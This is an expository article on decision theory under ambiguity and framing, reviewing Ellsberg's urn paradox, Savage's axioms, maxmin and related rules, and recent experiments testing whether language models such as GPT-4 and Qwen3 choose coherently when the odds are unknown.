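# Coherence of AI systems' choices under ambiguity and across different framings of a decision

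## Ambiguity, framing and coherent choice

An agent's choices are coherent when they fit together under some stated standard. Decision theorists have proposed several such standards in work on human choice, and psychologists and economists have documented people violating them for more than sixty years. More recently, researchers have run the same tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When the odds of a bet are unknown, these models often choose in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can justify. Some also change their choice when an experimenter rewords the decision without changing its content. Either pattern could reflect real incoherence or a consistent policy, meaning a single rule that fixes what the agent chooses in every situation of a given kind. The answer depends partly on which standard is applied.

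### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call a choice risky when the probabilities of its outcomes are known, as in roulette, and ambiguous when they are unknown or only partly known, as in a bet on how a newly elected president will perform. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921 between "measurable" and "unmeasurable" uncertainty. Many economists still use "uncertainty" to mean only the unmeasurable kind.

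This sense of "ambiguity" comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who tied it in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) to the amount, type and reliability of a person's information, and to whether the sources agree. So ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful but conflicting.

### One probability for every event

The usual standard for choice under ambiguity is subjective expected utility (SEU). An agent that meets it has one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. The probabilities are subjective, so two people may hold different ones without either being at fault.

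But where would a subjective probability come from if nobody knows the odds? The answer of this tradition is that bets reveal it. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, give a neat version. John must name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and after hearing the price, Patrick decides which of them buys the ticket and which sells it. Suppose John acts as if the event had a probability of 0.25. If he names $10, Patrick may make him sell for $10 a ticket that is worth $25 to him. If he names $40, he may have to buy at that price. Only $25 protects him on both sides, and so his price gives away his probability, whether or not he has ever put a number on it. (The stakes have to be small relative to his wealth, or his attitude to risk gets mixed in.)

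The statistician Leonard J. Savage turned this idea into a full theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed seven postulates about preferences and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as though maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. The proof concerns choices and needs no claim about what goes on in the chooser's head, which is convenient when the chooser is a language model. Savage offered the postulates as rules a reasonable person would want to follow on reflection, but he knew that people often fail to follow them.

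Under the sure-thing principle, the postulate that causes the trouble, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Pawitan and Lee explain it with a race between horses A, B and C. You can take a ticket that pays $100 if A wins or one that pays $100 if B wins, and you choose the A ticket. Now each ticket also pays $100 if C wins. You should still choose the A ticket, because the two tickets pay the same if C wins, and if C loses, you face the original choice.

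Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and so decides to buy without waiting for the result. Savage knew of almost no other principle of decision "that finds such ready acceptance". But Pawitan and Lee point out that the businessman compares only two acts, to buy or not to buy, while the formal postulate links two separate choices among four acts. The example illustrates a weaker and less disputed idea, that one option is better than another if it is better whatever happens. Some of the principle's intuitive appeal may come from this weaker idea.

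### Ellsberg's urns

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on yellow, and then between a bet on "red or black" and a bet on "yellow or black". *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024) uses this version. In Ellsberg's own version, the first choice is between red and black, but the argument is the same because black and yellow are interchangeable.

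| Bet | Red drawn | Yellow drawn | Black drawn | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or black | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Yellow or black | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People commonly choose red in the first choice and "yellow or black" in the second, taking the bet with known odds each time. This pair of choices is called the Ellsberg pattern. It suggests ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse.

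To see the conflict with SEU, give winning $100 a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. The expected utility of a bet is then just the probability of winning it. In the first choice, red beats yellow by

P(red) − P(yellow).

In the second choice, "red or black" beats "yellow or black" by

[P(red) + P(black)] − [P(yellow) + P(black)] = P(red) − P(yellow).

It is the same quantity, because P(black) cancels. Preferring red in the first choice requires P(red) > P(yellow), but preferring "yellow or black" in the second requires P(yellow) > P(red), so no set of probabilities satisfies both. In the sure-thing principle, black corresponds to horse C, because the second choice is the first with the same $100 added to both sides if a black ball is drawn.

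The argument does not depend on a third of the balls being red, so a strange belief about the urn's contents does not resolve the contradiction as long as the belief stays the same across the two choices. Nor does a dislike of risk, since every bet has the same two outcomes and the utilities only have to rank $100 above nothing. The contradiction does require strict preferences, which matters for experiments. A person who thinks yellow exactly as likely as red is indifferent in both choices, and may produce the Ellsberg pattern through the way they break the ties.

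Ellsberg also described a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people Ellsberg asked had no preference between the colours within either urn, but they preferred the known urn whether betting on red or black. An SEU agent with these preferences would have to consider each colour less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, so its two probabilities for the unknown urn would add up to less than 1. Letting people first draw one red and one black ball from the unknown urn made them a little less reluctant to use it, but the pattern remained. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which violates the postulates just as much.

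Ellsberg's evidence was informal: answers from colleagues and seminar audiences, many of them leading theorists, with no controlled experiment. What made it hard to dismiss was how they reacted when Ellsberg showed them the conflict. Some, such as the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to the postulates. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa felt the pull of the violating choices and also felt guilty about it. Others reconsidered and stood by their answers, and Savage was one of them. Ellsberg concluded that the behaviour was "deliberate and orderly" and that a simple decision rule could describe it. (The best-known rule of this kind, maxmin expected utility, ranks each option by its expected utility under the worst probabilities the agent considers possible.)

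### How often people choose this way

Results from controlled experiments are more mixed than the textbooks suggest. For the three-colour urn, Nobandegani and colleagues take their human figures from a 2012 study by Weber and Tan, in which 59.78% of participants chose red over yellow and 71.51% chose "yellow or black" over "red or black". The Ellsberg pattern requires the same person to make both choices, and these separate percentages don't show how many people did. If the same people answered both questions, between 31% and 60% of them made both choices.

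Ambiguity aversion varies greatly with the number of urns in the experiment. Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, cite a tally in which ambiguity-averse responses averaged 66% across ten studies with two urns but 27% across seven studies with a single urn. People may find it harder to spot which bet is ambiguous when two colours win, but when the same researchers tested this idea by stating the odds explicitly, ambiguity aversion did not increase.

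An earlier experiment by three members of that team went further. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* (2012), used decks of cards in place of urns and varied the proportion of red cards. For each subject they searched for the proportion that left the subject indifferent between red and one unknown colour (call it r₁), and then for the proportion that left the subject indifferent in the matching two-colour choice (r₂). This closes the gap about ties, because it measures how strong a preference is as well as its direction. The candidate rules then make different predictions:

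- A subject who obeys the sure-thing principle has r₁ = r₂.
- A subject who treats the two unknown colours as equally likely has r₁ = r₂ = 1/3. This is the old principle of insufficient reason.
- A clearly ambiguity-averse subject has r₁ below 1/3 and r₂ above it: willing to bet on red even when red is scarce, and wanting a lot of red in the deck before giving up the known odds of the other two colours.

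The principle of insufficient reason predicted choices substantially better than any alternative. Ambiguity aversion was only a secondary tendency, though the researchers had expected plenty of it. About a third of all observations fell in just four of the grid's 64 cells, those around the equal-chances point.

Two features of the design probably lowered the measured rate of ambiguity aversion. First, the experimenters counted out and shuffled the cards in front of the subjects to remove any suspicion of a rigged deck. Ellsberg had already noted that a sensible subject might wonder about that. Second, they required aversion in both kinds of choice. On the one-colour bets alone, 73% of the observations in one version of the experiment would have counted as ambiguity-averse. In Weber and Tan's figures, the two-colour choice has the larger majority, so neither choice can reliably substitute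 for the pair.

The later study by Voorhoeve and colleagues weakens the result somewhat. Across its four versions, roughly 45% of observations fitted at least weak ambiguity aversion (r₁ below r₂), while between 36% and 52% fitted the sure-thing principle. So some people treat unknown colours as equally likely and others avoid them, in proportions that vary with the details of the experiment. A language model that always shows the Ellsberg pattern behaves more uniformly than people do.

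### The same decision in other words

The second standard of coherence is that choices should not depend on how the options are described. The classic test is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). The two psychologists asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. The students favoured the certain option by 72% to 28%.

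A separate group of 155 people read the same story with the programmes described by how many people would die. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, and 78% chose the gamble. Both groups had the same options, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and the gambles have the same probabilities and outcomes.

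Tversky and Kahneman define a decision's frame as the chooser's conception of its acts, outcomes and contingencies. The frame depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the chooser's habits and personal characteristics. A framing effect occurs when describing the same options and outcomes in different words changes the choice. They hold that preferences should not reverse when the frame changes, just as the taller of two mountains should not look shorter when the viewer moves.

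Reversals can cost money. In another of their problems, people made two decisions together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both of these choices ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. When the researchers presented the combinations already added up, all 86 respondents chose the better one.

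This demand is more basic than the sure-thing principle. An agent that rejects Savage's postulates should still give the same answer to the same question, and Tversky and Kahneman call independence from description the "more fundamental requirement". The disease problem states every probability, so it involves no ambiguity. A worst-case rule for unknown odds may excuse the Ellsberg pattern, but it doesn't excuse someone who chooses to save 200 people under one wording and takes the gamble under the other.

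Wording can also affect the results of ambiguity tests. In the first version of the card experiment, Binmore and colleagues labelled the two-colour bets "not-red wins" and "not-black wins". In the second they named the winning colours, and the responses shifted significantly. But they had also moved from a laboratory at Harvard to one in London, so the wording may not explain the whole shift.

### A language model's answers as choices

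All of this assumes that the agent has made a choice, a term that needs careful definition for a language model. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and samples a token from them, so it may give different answers to the same question.

A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting it into a probability. Suppose a model must answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and the score for A is higher by 1. The model answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, it gives the top-scoring answer almost every time. Nobandegani and colleagues set the temperature to 0 when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the urn, as earlier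 studies had done.

Sampling at temperature zero makes a result easy to repeat, but it hides how close the decision was. A model that favours red 51 to 49 gives the same answer as one that favours it 99 to 1. This is a worse form of the problem of ties, because a slight preference in each of the two choices is enough to produce a perfect Ellsberg pattern. Experimenters can instead sample many answers at a higher temperature and report the share for each option, but that share depends partly on the temperature they pick.

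Shares should also be compared with a baseline. A model that answered both urn questions by tossing a fair coin would show the Ellsberg pattern in a quarter of the pairs and the reverse pattern in another quarter. It would therefore violate the sure-thing principle in half the pairs despite having no attitude to ambiguity. A raw count of violations is hard to interpret without knowing whether one pattern is more common than the other, and by how much.

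People also answer inconsistently when choices are repeated, so it would be unfair to hold models to a standard of consistency that humans fail. Voorhoeve and colleagues gave each of 400 subjects essentially the same set of choices four times. Only 9% gave the same answers throughout, and the researchers classed 28% as highly inconsistent. The more consistent subjects were much more likely to treat the unknown colours as equally likely, but the rate of ambiguity aversion hardly changed with consistency, so ambiguity aversion in people does not appear to be a by-product of careless answering. The same comparison is easy to run on a model, because an experimenter can ask it a question hundreds of times in fresh conversations, where it has no memory of its earlier answers.

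The other setting that can affect a model's choices is reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Some models let the user switch it on or off. With reasoning on, much of the randomness moves into the steps, because the final answer may be nearly settled once the model has written, for example, that it should compare worst cases. A model can answer the same question differently in the two modes, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. Savage and Ellsberg both cared most about what people choose after taking time to think. The reasoning mode is closer to that, but models give many everyday answers without it.

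There are four competing views of the models' choices. The first is that a model follows a consistent rule for unknown odds, which departs from SEU but is coherent by its own standard. The second is that the model is a Bayesian with unstated beliefs. On this view it maximises expected utility, and its choices only look odd because the experimenter has left out something it takes into account, such as the chance that someone stacked the urn against it. The third is that the choices are incoherent, and that an agent which makes them can be led into avoidable losses. The fourth is that the answers vary so much with wording and chance that the model has no stable preference to assess by any of these standards.

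## What language models choose when the odds are unknown

Only a few studies have tested language models on Ellsberg's urn problem, and their main results are similar. Most models take the bet with known odds, and several always do. This alone doesn't establish ambiguity aversion, because a model could make the same choices if it assigned worse odds to the unknown urn, if it were indifferent and always broke ties the same way, or if it picked whichever option came first. The experiments differ in how many of these explanations they rule out.

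### GPT-4 and the three-colour urn

In the oldest of these tests, Nobandegani and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 both choices from the three-colour urn. The model chose red over yellow and then "yellow or black" over "red or black", which is the Ellsberg pattern.

They also tried the Allais paradox, in which people violate expected utility even though they know every probability. One gamble offers a 33% chance of $2,500 and another a 34% chance of $2,400. In data that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, 83% of people chose the first. When a 66% chance of $2,400 was added to both gambles, making the second a sure $2,400, only 18% chose the first. An agent that maximises expected utility would not switch, because the addition is the same for both gambles. GPT-4 chose the first gamble both times, calculating that it was worth $825 against $816, and then $2,409 against $2,400. It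 was also consistent in a second version of the paradox, which multiplies both chances of winning by the same factor.

The extra 66% chance plays the same role as the black ball in Ellsberg's urn. So GPT-4 ignored a shared outcome when it knew the odds, but let one affect its choice when it didn't. This suggests that ambiguity made the difference. A more mundane explanation could be that expected value determines the choice in the Allais problem but not in the urn problem, where the model has no probability for yellow. If it assumes that yellow and black are equally likely, the two bets in each choice have the same expected value, and the model has to choose on some other basis.

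GPT-4's explanation of its first choice suggests that it may have compared the bets by their worst cases, as maxmin expected utility does. It wrote that the chance of drawing yellow could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and it called red "the safer choice" because red guarantees a chance of 1/3.

GPT-4's explanation for the second choice was different and partly wrong. It wrote that "yellow or black" always has 60 winning balls, so this bet "gives me a higher chance of winning". But "red or black" has 90 winning balls minus the number of yellow ones, so it is the better bet whenever fewer than 30 balls are yellow. GPT-4 mentioned the best case for "red or black" (90 winning balls) but not the worst (30). A worst-case rule would have picked the same bet, but GPT-4 didn't apply one here. Because of these errors, Nobandegani and colleagues advise caution about calling the pattern ambiguity aversion.

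The published answers also differ in whether the reasoning comes before the choice. GPT-4 did the arithmetic before naming its choice on the Allais problems, but on the urn problem it named its choice in the first sentence and gave its reasons afterwards. A model writes one token at a time, so reasons written after a choice can't have produced it. Some of the difference between GPT-4's results on the two paradoxes may therefore come from whether it worked through the problem before choosing.

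Nobandegani and colleagues then added what they call the invariance principle to the prompt: when two options share an event, you can safely remove it from both. GPT-4 now chose red in the first choice and "red or black" in the second, which is consistent with SEU. In the second choice, it removed black from both options, leaving red against yellow, and picked red because it offered "a guaranteed 30 out of 90 chance", while yellow might offer less.

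GPT-4 became consistent in an odd way. Its reason was still a preference for known odds, but that reason led it to give up a known 2/3 chance of winning for "red or black", which has an unknown chance between 1/3 and 1. The prompt removed the contradiction between the two choices without removing the dislike of unknown odds that seemed to cause it. The prompt also came close to dictating the answer, since the invariance principle restates the sure-thing principle.

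The experiment has other limits. GPT-4's answers varied between runs even at temperature 0, and some of its explanations under the invariance prompt were also wrong. The researchers report that GPT-4 made each choice more often than chance (p < 0.01), but they don't report how often. A 60–40 split over 200 runs would pass that test. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which may have included these problems. However, if GPT-4 had only memorised how people usually answer, it should also have shown the Allais pattern.

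### Small models that reason

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a simpler choice between two urns. One holds 25 red and 25 black balls. The other holds 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn wins the same prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the prize and the wording, and randomized the order of the urns.

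The index of ambiguity aversion is the share of choices in which a model took the known urn. It is 1 for a model that always takes that urn and about 0.5 for one that favors neither. The models always output the highest-scoring token, as at temperature 0, so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. A high index therefore means that the model kept choosing the known urn when the prize, the wording and the order of the options changed, but it doesn't measure how strong the preference was.

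The models were small by current standards. They included Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion. They also included two 7-billion-parameter versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, one of which reasons before it answers. Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning on or off.

Most of these models were close to the ceiling, far above typical human levels, but Qwen3-8B behaved erratically and varied a good deal between the two reasoning settings. The researchers found that the Olmo 3 version without reasoning, which had looked neutral at first, was mostly following the order in which the options appeared. Because that order was random, a model that picks by position gets an index of about 0.5, the same as a model that is truly neutral about ambiguity.

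*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) raises a similar problem for experiments on people: what looks like an attitude to ambiguity may really be a failure to satisfy more basic axioms. Tak and colleagues did test some basic axioms separately, using choices without ambiguity. They checked four conditions that together imply expected utility:

- Completeness: the model picks the same option when the two options swap places.
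- Transitivity: its preferences don't run in a circle.
- Continuity: as the chance of a gamble's better prize rises from 0 to 100%, the model switches between the gamble and a sure sum only once.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't reverse the choice.

Models with reasoning on satisfied these conditions more often than models without it. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", because such models often fail even these tests. Independence is the closest of the four conditions to the sure-thing principle, but its test includes every probability and an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model could pass this test and still show the Ellsberg pattern, as GPT-4's answers to the Allais problem illustrate.

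Reasoning also brought choices under risk close to expected value. When Qwen3-4B had to choose between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. It weighted outcomes nearly in line with their stated probabilities and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. General risk aversion therefore can't explain why it avoids the urn with unknown odds.

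Tak and colleagues list strong ambiguity avoidance among the failures that persist when reasoning is on, but it is compatible with maximising expected value. If red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, a $30 prize makes a bet on either urn worth $15, so a model that maximises expected value loses nothing by always choosing the known one. All of these experiments offer the same prize for both bets in each choice, so they show which urn a model prefers but not how much expected value it would give up to avoid ambiguity. To measure that, an experimenter would have to raise the unknown urn's prize until the model switches. The card experiment by Binmore and colleagues measured the strength of ambiguity avoidance in people.

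### Making the models sad

Tak and colleagues also tested whether inducing sadness, which tends to weaken ambiguity aversion in people, changes the models' choices. They induced it in two ways. In the first, they prompted the model to pretend to be a sad person. In the second, called steering, they left the prompt unchanged and added a vector to the model's internal activations while it wrote. They derived this vector from the difference between the activations that sad and neutral texts produce.

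Prompting and steering had opposite effects on Qwen3-4B. The prompt made it choose the known urn slightly more often, and its index stayed near the ceiling whether the prompt specified mild or intense sadness. Steering lowered the index, most at high stakes, and a stronger vector lowered it further. Steering had a similar effect on the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

The index's fall towards 0.5 under steering probably reflects both a real shift in the model's preferences, similar to the human effect, and somewhat more random answers. Emotional steering modestly reduced compliance with the four axioms, and stronger steering reduced it further. In the tests with known odds, a strong enough fear vector made Qwen3-4B less responsive to expected value. But its urn choices still depended on the stakes under steering, which would not happen if they were purely random.

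### Asking about both colours

Because Tak and colleagues paid only for red, their test can't show the Ellsberg pattern. Suppose a model believes that 40% of the balls in the unknown urn are red. Under SEU, it should bet on red from the known urn and on black from the unknown one. If the experimenter asks only about red, this model looks just like an ambiguity-averse one. The experimenter would also have to ask the matching question about black to distinguish them.

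Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked both questions of older models. They used Ellsberg's two-urn version. The model chooses which urn to draw from if red pays $20, then chooses again if black pays $20. For each choice it gives its confidence, a brief explanation, and whether its reasoning was mainly intuitive or analytical. The researchers ran the prompt 100 times on each model at a temperature of 0.5.

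They classed an answer as "human-like" if it departed from expected utility in the way most people do, which here means taking the known urn for both colours. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all did so in every run. Of the sixteen questions in the study, this was the only one on which all four models gave the human-like answer every time. They varied much more on the other five questions about preferences:

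| Human-like pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the known urn for both colours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plays safe with gains but gambles with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Gives small probabilities too much weight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Makes a trip to save $5 on a cheap item but not on a dear one | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
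| Is impatient only when the earlier payment is today | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

If both choices are strict preferences, no fixed belief about the colours can explain the first row. Random answers cannot explain it either, because they would produce this pattern in only a quarter of the runs. The label "human-like" describes the direction of the answer better than its frequency, since people in the two-urn studies mentioned earlier avoided ambiguity about two-thirds of the time.

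The sampling settings may make the models look more uniform than they are. Bini and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If one option has more than 90% after the temperature adjustment, the other never appears. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns odds of 3 to 1 into odds of 9 to 1. So if the temperature was applied before the cutoff, as is usual, a model that would name the known urn just over 75% of the time at temperature 1 would name it 100 times out of 100 here.

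The layout of the prompt may also affect the answers. The known urn comes first in both questions, so a model that always picked the first option would get a perfect score for ambiguity aversion. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because none of the four models picked the first option throughout the question about gains and losses, which has the same layout. But a model could still favour the first option when it has no other reason to choose. Both urn questions also appear in one prompt, and although the model is told to treat them as separate, it may repeat its first answer in the second.

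### Ties and instructions

The most serious remaining gap is that neither Bini and colleagues nor Tak and colleagues let a model answer that the two urns were equally good. A model that is indifferent between the urns, but breaks ties by taking the option it can describe more precisely, will choose the known urn every time without violating SEU.

Tak and colleagues included "Indifferent" as an option in their tests of the four axioms, and models did sometimes choose it. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote at length about interest rates when choosing between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, then answered "Indifferent". Offered $20 or $30, it wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money and that it should answer "Indifferent", but it then answered $30, which shows that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its answer. Some models might well choose "Indifferent" on the urns too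 if they had that option.

If models choose the known urn only to break ties, a suitable instruction should change the choice easily. The evidence on this is mixed. Nobandegani and colleagues changed GPT-4's answer by stating the invariance principle. Bini and colleagues gave models a more general instruction, to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. Averaged over twelve models and all six preference questions, this raised the share of rational answers by only about 4 percentage points. The two results need not conflict, because maximising expected utility doesn't determine the choice when expected utilities are equal, whereas the invariance principle requires the same choice in both halves of the three-colour problem.

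It is also unclear how ambiguity aversion changes as models improve. Across the six preference questions, Bini and colleagues found that the four large models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2. They suspect that the cause is training on human feedback, in which people's ratings shape the model's answers, but they didn't test this. In Tak and colleagues' tests, reasoning moved models the other way, towards expected value, though most still preferred the known urn. Neither trend is much evidence about larger models that have both kinds of training.

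### How thin the evidence is

Published Ellsberg-style tests on the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) is a study of method that uses language models only as an illustration. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar design, in which the model chooses between a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and a chance described only in words. Vague words are a kind of ambiguity, but they still give some idea of how likely the prize is, whereas Ellsberg's unknown urn gives no reason to favour either colour.

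The clearest evidence of the Ellsberg pattern comes from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, none of which is a reasoning model. The reasoning models that Tak and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters, and they answered only the question about red.

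## The view that models follow a consistent rule for unknown odds

The Ellsberg pattern is contradictory only if the agent has to use the same probabilities in both choices. Several decision rules drop that requirement. An agent following one of these rules compares how each bet would do under all the probabilities it can't rule out, and it picks red in the first choice and "yellow or black" in the second without changing its mind. According to the first of the four views, language models apply such a rule whenever the odds are unknown.

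### The worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, set out the best known of these rules. (The journal version appeared in 1989.) Their idea is that a person who knows too little to settle on one set of probabilities keeps several in play. Call this collection C. For each bet, the agent works out the expected utility under every member of C and keeps the lowest figure:

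V(bet) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of the bet under P.

It then chooses the bet with the highest V.

In the three-colour urn, if C contains every possible split of the sixty black and yellow balls and the $100 prize counts as 100 units of utility, a bet on red is worth 33.3 under every split. Yellow is worth 0 because there may be no yellow balls, and "red or black" is worth 33.3 because there may be no black ones. "Yellow or black" is worth 66.7 under every split. So the agent chooses red over yellow, and "yellow or black" over "red or black".

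The contradiction disappears because the worst split depends on the bet. The worst split is sixty black balls for a bet on yellow, and sixty yellow balls for a bet on "red or black". An SEU agent must judge both bets by the same split, or by one fixed average of the splits.

It matters that the rule compares expected utilities rather than payoffs, because an agent that looked only at the worst possible payoff would be indifferent between all four bets, each of which can pay nothing. Ellsberg made this point against the rules available in 1961, including one that minimises regret, the gap between what an option pays and what the best option would have paid. Adding $100 to both options when black is drawn leaves every regret unchanged, so a regret minimiser has no reason to switch.

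C can also be much narrower than in this example. The pattern appears as long as C includes one probability of yellow below 1/3 and one above. With a range of 32% to 35%, yellow is worth 32 and "red or black" is worth 65, so the agent still prefers the known bet both times. The pattern alone is therefore very weak evidence of how cautious an agent is.

### What the rule keeps and what it drops

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent chooses by this rule, for some utility function and some set C, if and only if its preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of the axioms are standard: the agent can rank any two options, the ranking has no cycles, and an option that is at least as good as another whatever happens ranks at least as high.

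Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom, which plays the role of the sure-thing principle in their setting. The usual axiom requires that mixing the same third option into each of two options never changes how the two are ranked. They require this only when the third option is constant, meaning that it offers the same prospects whatever the state of the world.

Their reason is that mixing bets can hedge against unknown odds. In Ellsberg's unknown urn of red and black balls, if any ratio is possible, a $100 bet on either colour has a worst-case value of $0. If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the ratio, so the mixture has a worst-case value of $50. Under the usual independence axiom, the agent cannot prefer the mixture, because a mixture of two equally good options must be exactly as good as each of them.

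The same thing happens in the three-colour urn. The extra $100 on black hedges the yellow bet, because black becomes more likely as yellow becomes less likely. Adding it to the red bet makes known odds unknown. On this account, a shared outcome can matter because it changes how much the agent knows about its chances. This is the most direct reason to doubt the sure-thing principle when odds are unknown, and it doesn't apply when they are known.

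Maxmin keeps Savage's complete ordering but drops his sure-thing principle. Gilboa and Schmeidler used a setting where the outcomes of acts are lotteries, but Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) later found axioms for the same rule in Savage's setting.

The weakened axiom still applies in full to lotteries with known odds, so a maxmin agent maximises ordinary expected utility whenever it knows the probabilities. It should therefore avoid the Allais paradox but still show the Ellsberg pattern. GPT-4 did this, and the reasoning model Qwen3-4B showed a similar contrast between known and unknown odds. Many people show both paradoxes, so a rule of this kind describes these models better than it describes a typical human subject. Showing the Ellsberg pattern without the Allais paradox is the best published evidence for the view, although breaking ties towards known odds would also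 produce this result.

### Softer versions

With the widest C, maxmin is a very harsh rule. It gives a $100 ticket on yellow the same value as no ticket at all, so the agent would swap it for a dollar. A milder rule gives some weight to the best case:

V(bet) = α × worst-case expected utility + (1 − α) × best-case expected utility.

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case, and economists call the rule α-maxmin. Red and "yellow or black" keep their values of 33.3 and 66.7, because their odds are known. Yellow ranges from 0 to 66.7, so it is worth 66.7 × (1 − α). "Red or black" ranges from 33.3 to 100, so it is worth 100 − 66.7α. The agent prefers red to yellow when

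33.3 > 66.7 × (1 − α), that is, when α > 1/2,

and prefers "yellow or black" to "red or black" when

66.7 > 100 − 66.7α, that is, again when α > 1/2.

Both choices flip when α is one half. The agent shows the Ellsberg pattern when α is above one half, is indifferent in both choices when it is exactly one half, and takes the unknown odds both times when it is below one half, as a small minority of people do. If the agent considers the full range of splits, no value of α makes it strictly prefer red in the first choice and "red or black" in the second. GPT-4 gave that pair of answers after the experimenters added the invariance principle to its prompt, so if it had been following a rule of this kind, the added prompt must have displaced it.

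Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of a bet's worst-case value and its value under a best estimate of the odds. The weight on the estimate, ρ, is the agent's confidence in it. If the estimate is that yellow and black are equally likely, and ρ is 1/4, then yellow is worth 8.3 and "red or black" is worth 41.7, each 25 less than the corresponding bet with known odds. If the agent sees a few balls drawn and its confidence rises to 3/4, the values become 25 and 58.3, and both gaps shrink to 8.3. At full confidence the gaps disappear and the agent satisfies Savage's axioms. In this urn the estimate lies exactly halfway between the worst and best cases, so Ellsberg's rule is the same as α-maxmin with α = 1 − ρ/2.

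A third approach treats the urn's composition as uncertain in its own right. In Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, the agent has a probability μ for each possible set of odds. For each set of odds it works out the bet's expected utility, passes the result through an increasing function φ, and averages:

V(bet) = the average, weighted by μ, of φ(expected utility of the bet under those odds).

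If φ is a straight line, only the overall average matters and the agent obeys SEU. If φ flattens out as utility rises, bad sets of odds lower the value more than good ones raise it, and the agent is ambiguity-averse.

For example, suppose the agent thinks two urns are equally likely, one where all sixty unknown balls are yellow and one where all sixty are black. Let φ be the square root. A bet on yellow has an expected utility of 66.7 in the first urn and 0 in the second. The square roots of these are 8.16 and 0, which average 4.08, and squaring that average gives a value of 16.7 on the original scale. A bet on "red or black" has an expected utility of 33.3 in the first urn and 100 in the second, and the same calculation gives a value of 62.2.

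| Bet | Maxmin | α-maxmin with α = 0.7 | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Red or black | 33.3 | 53.3 | 62.2 |
| Yellow or black | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

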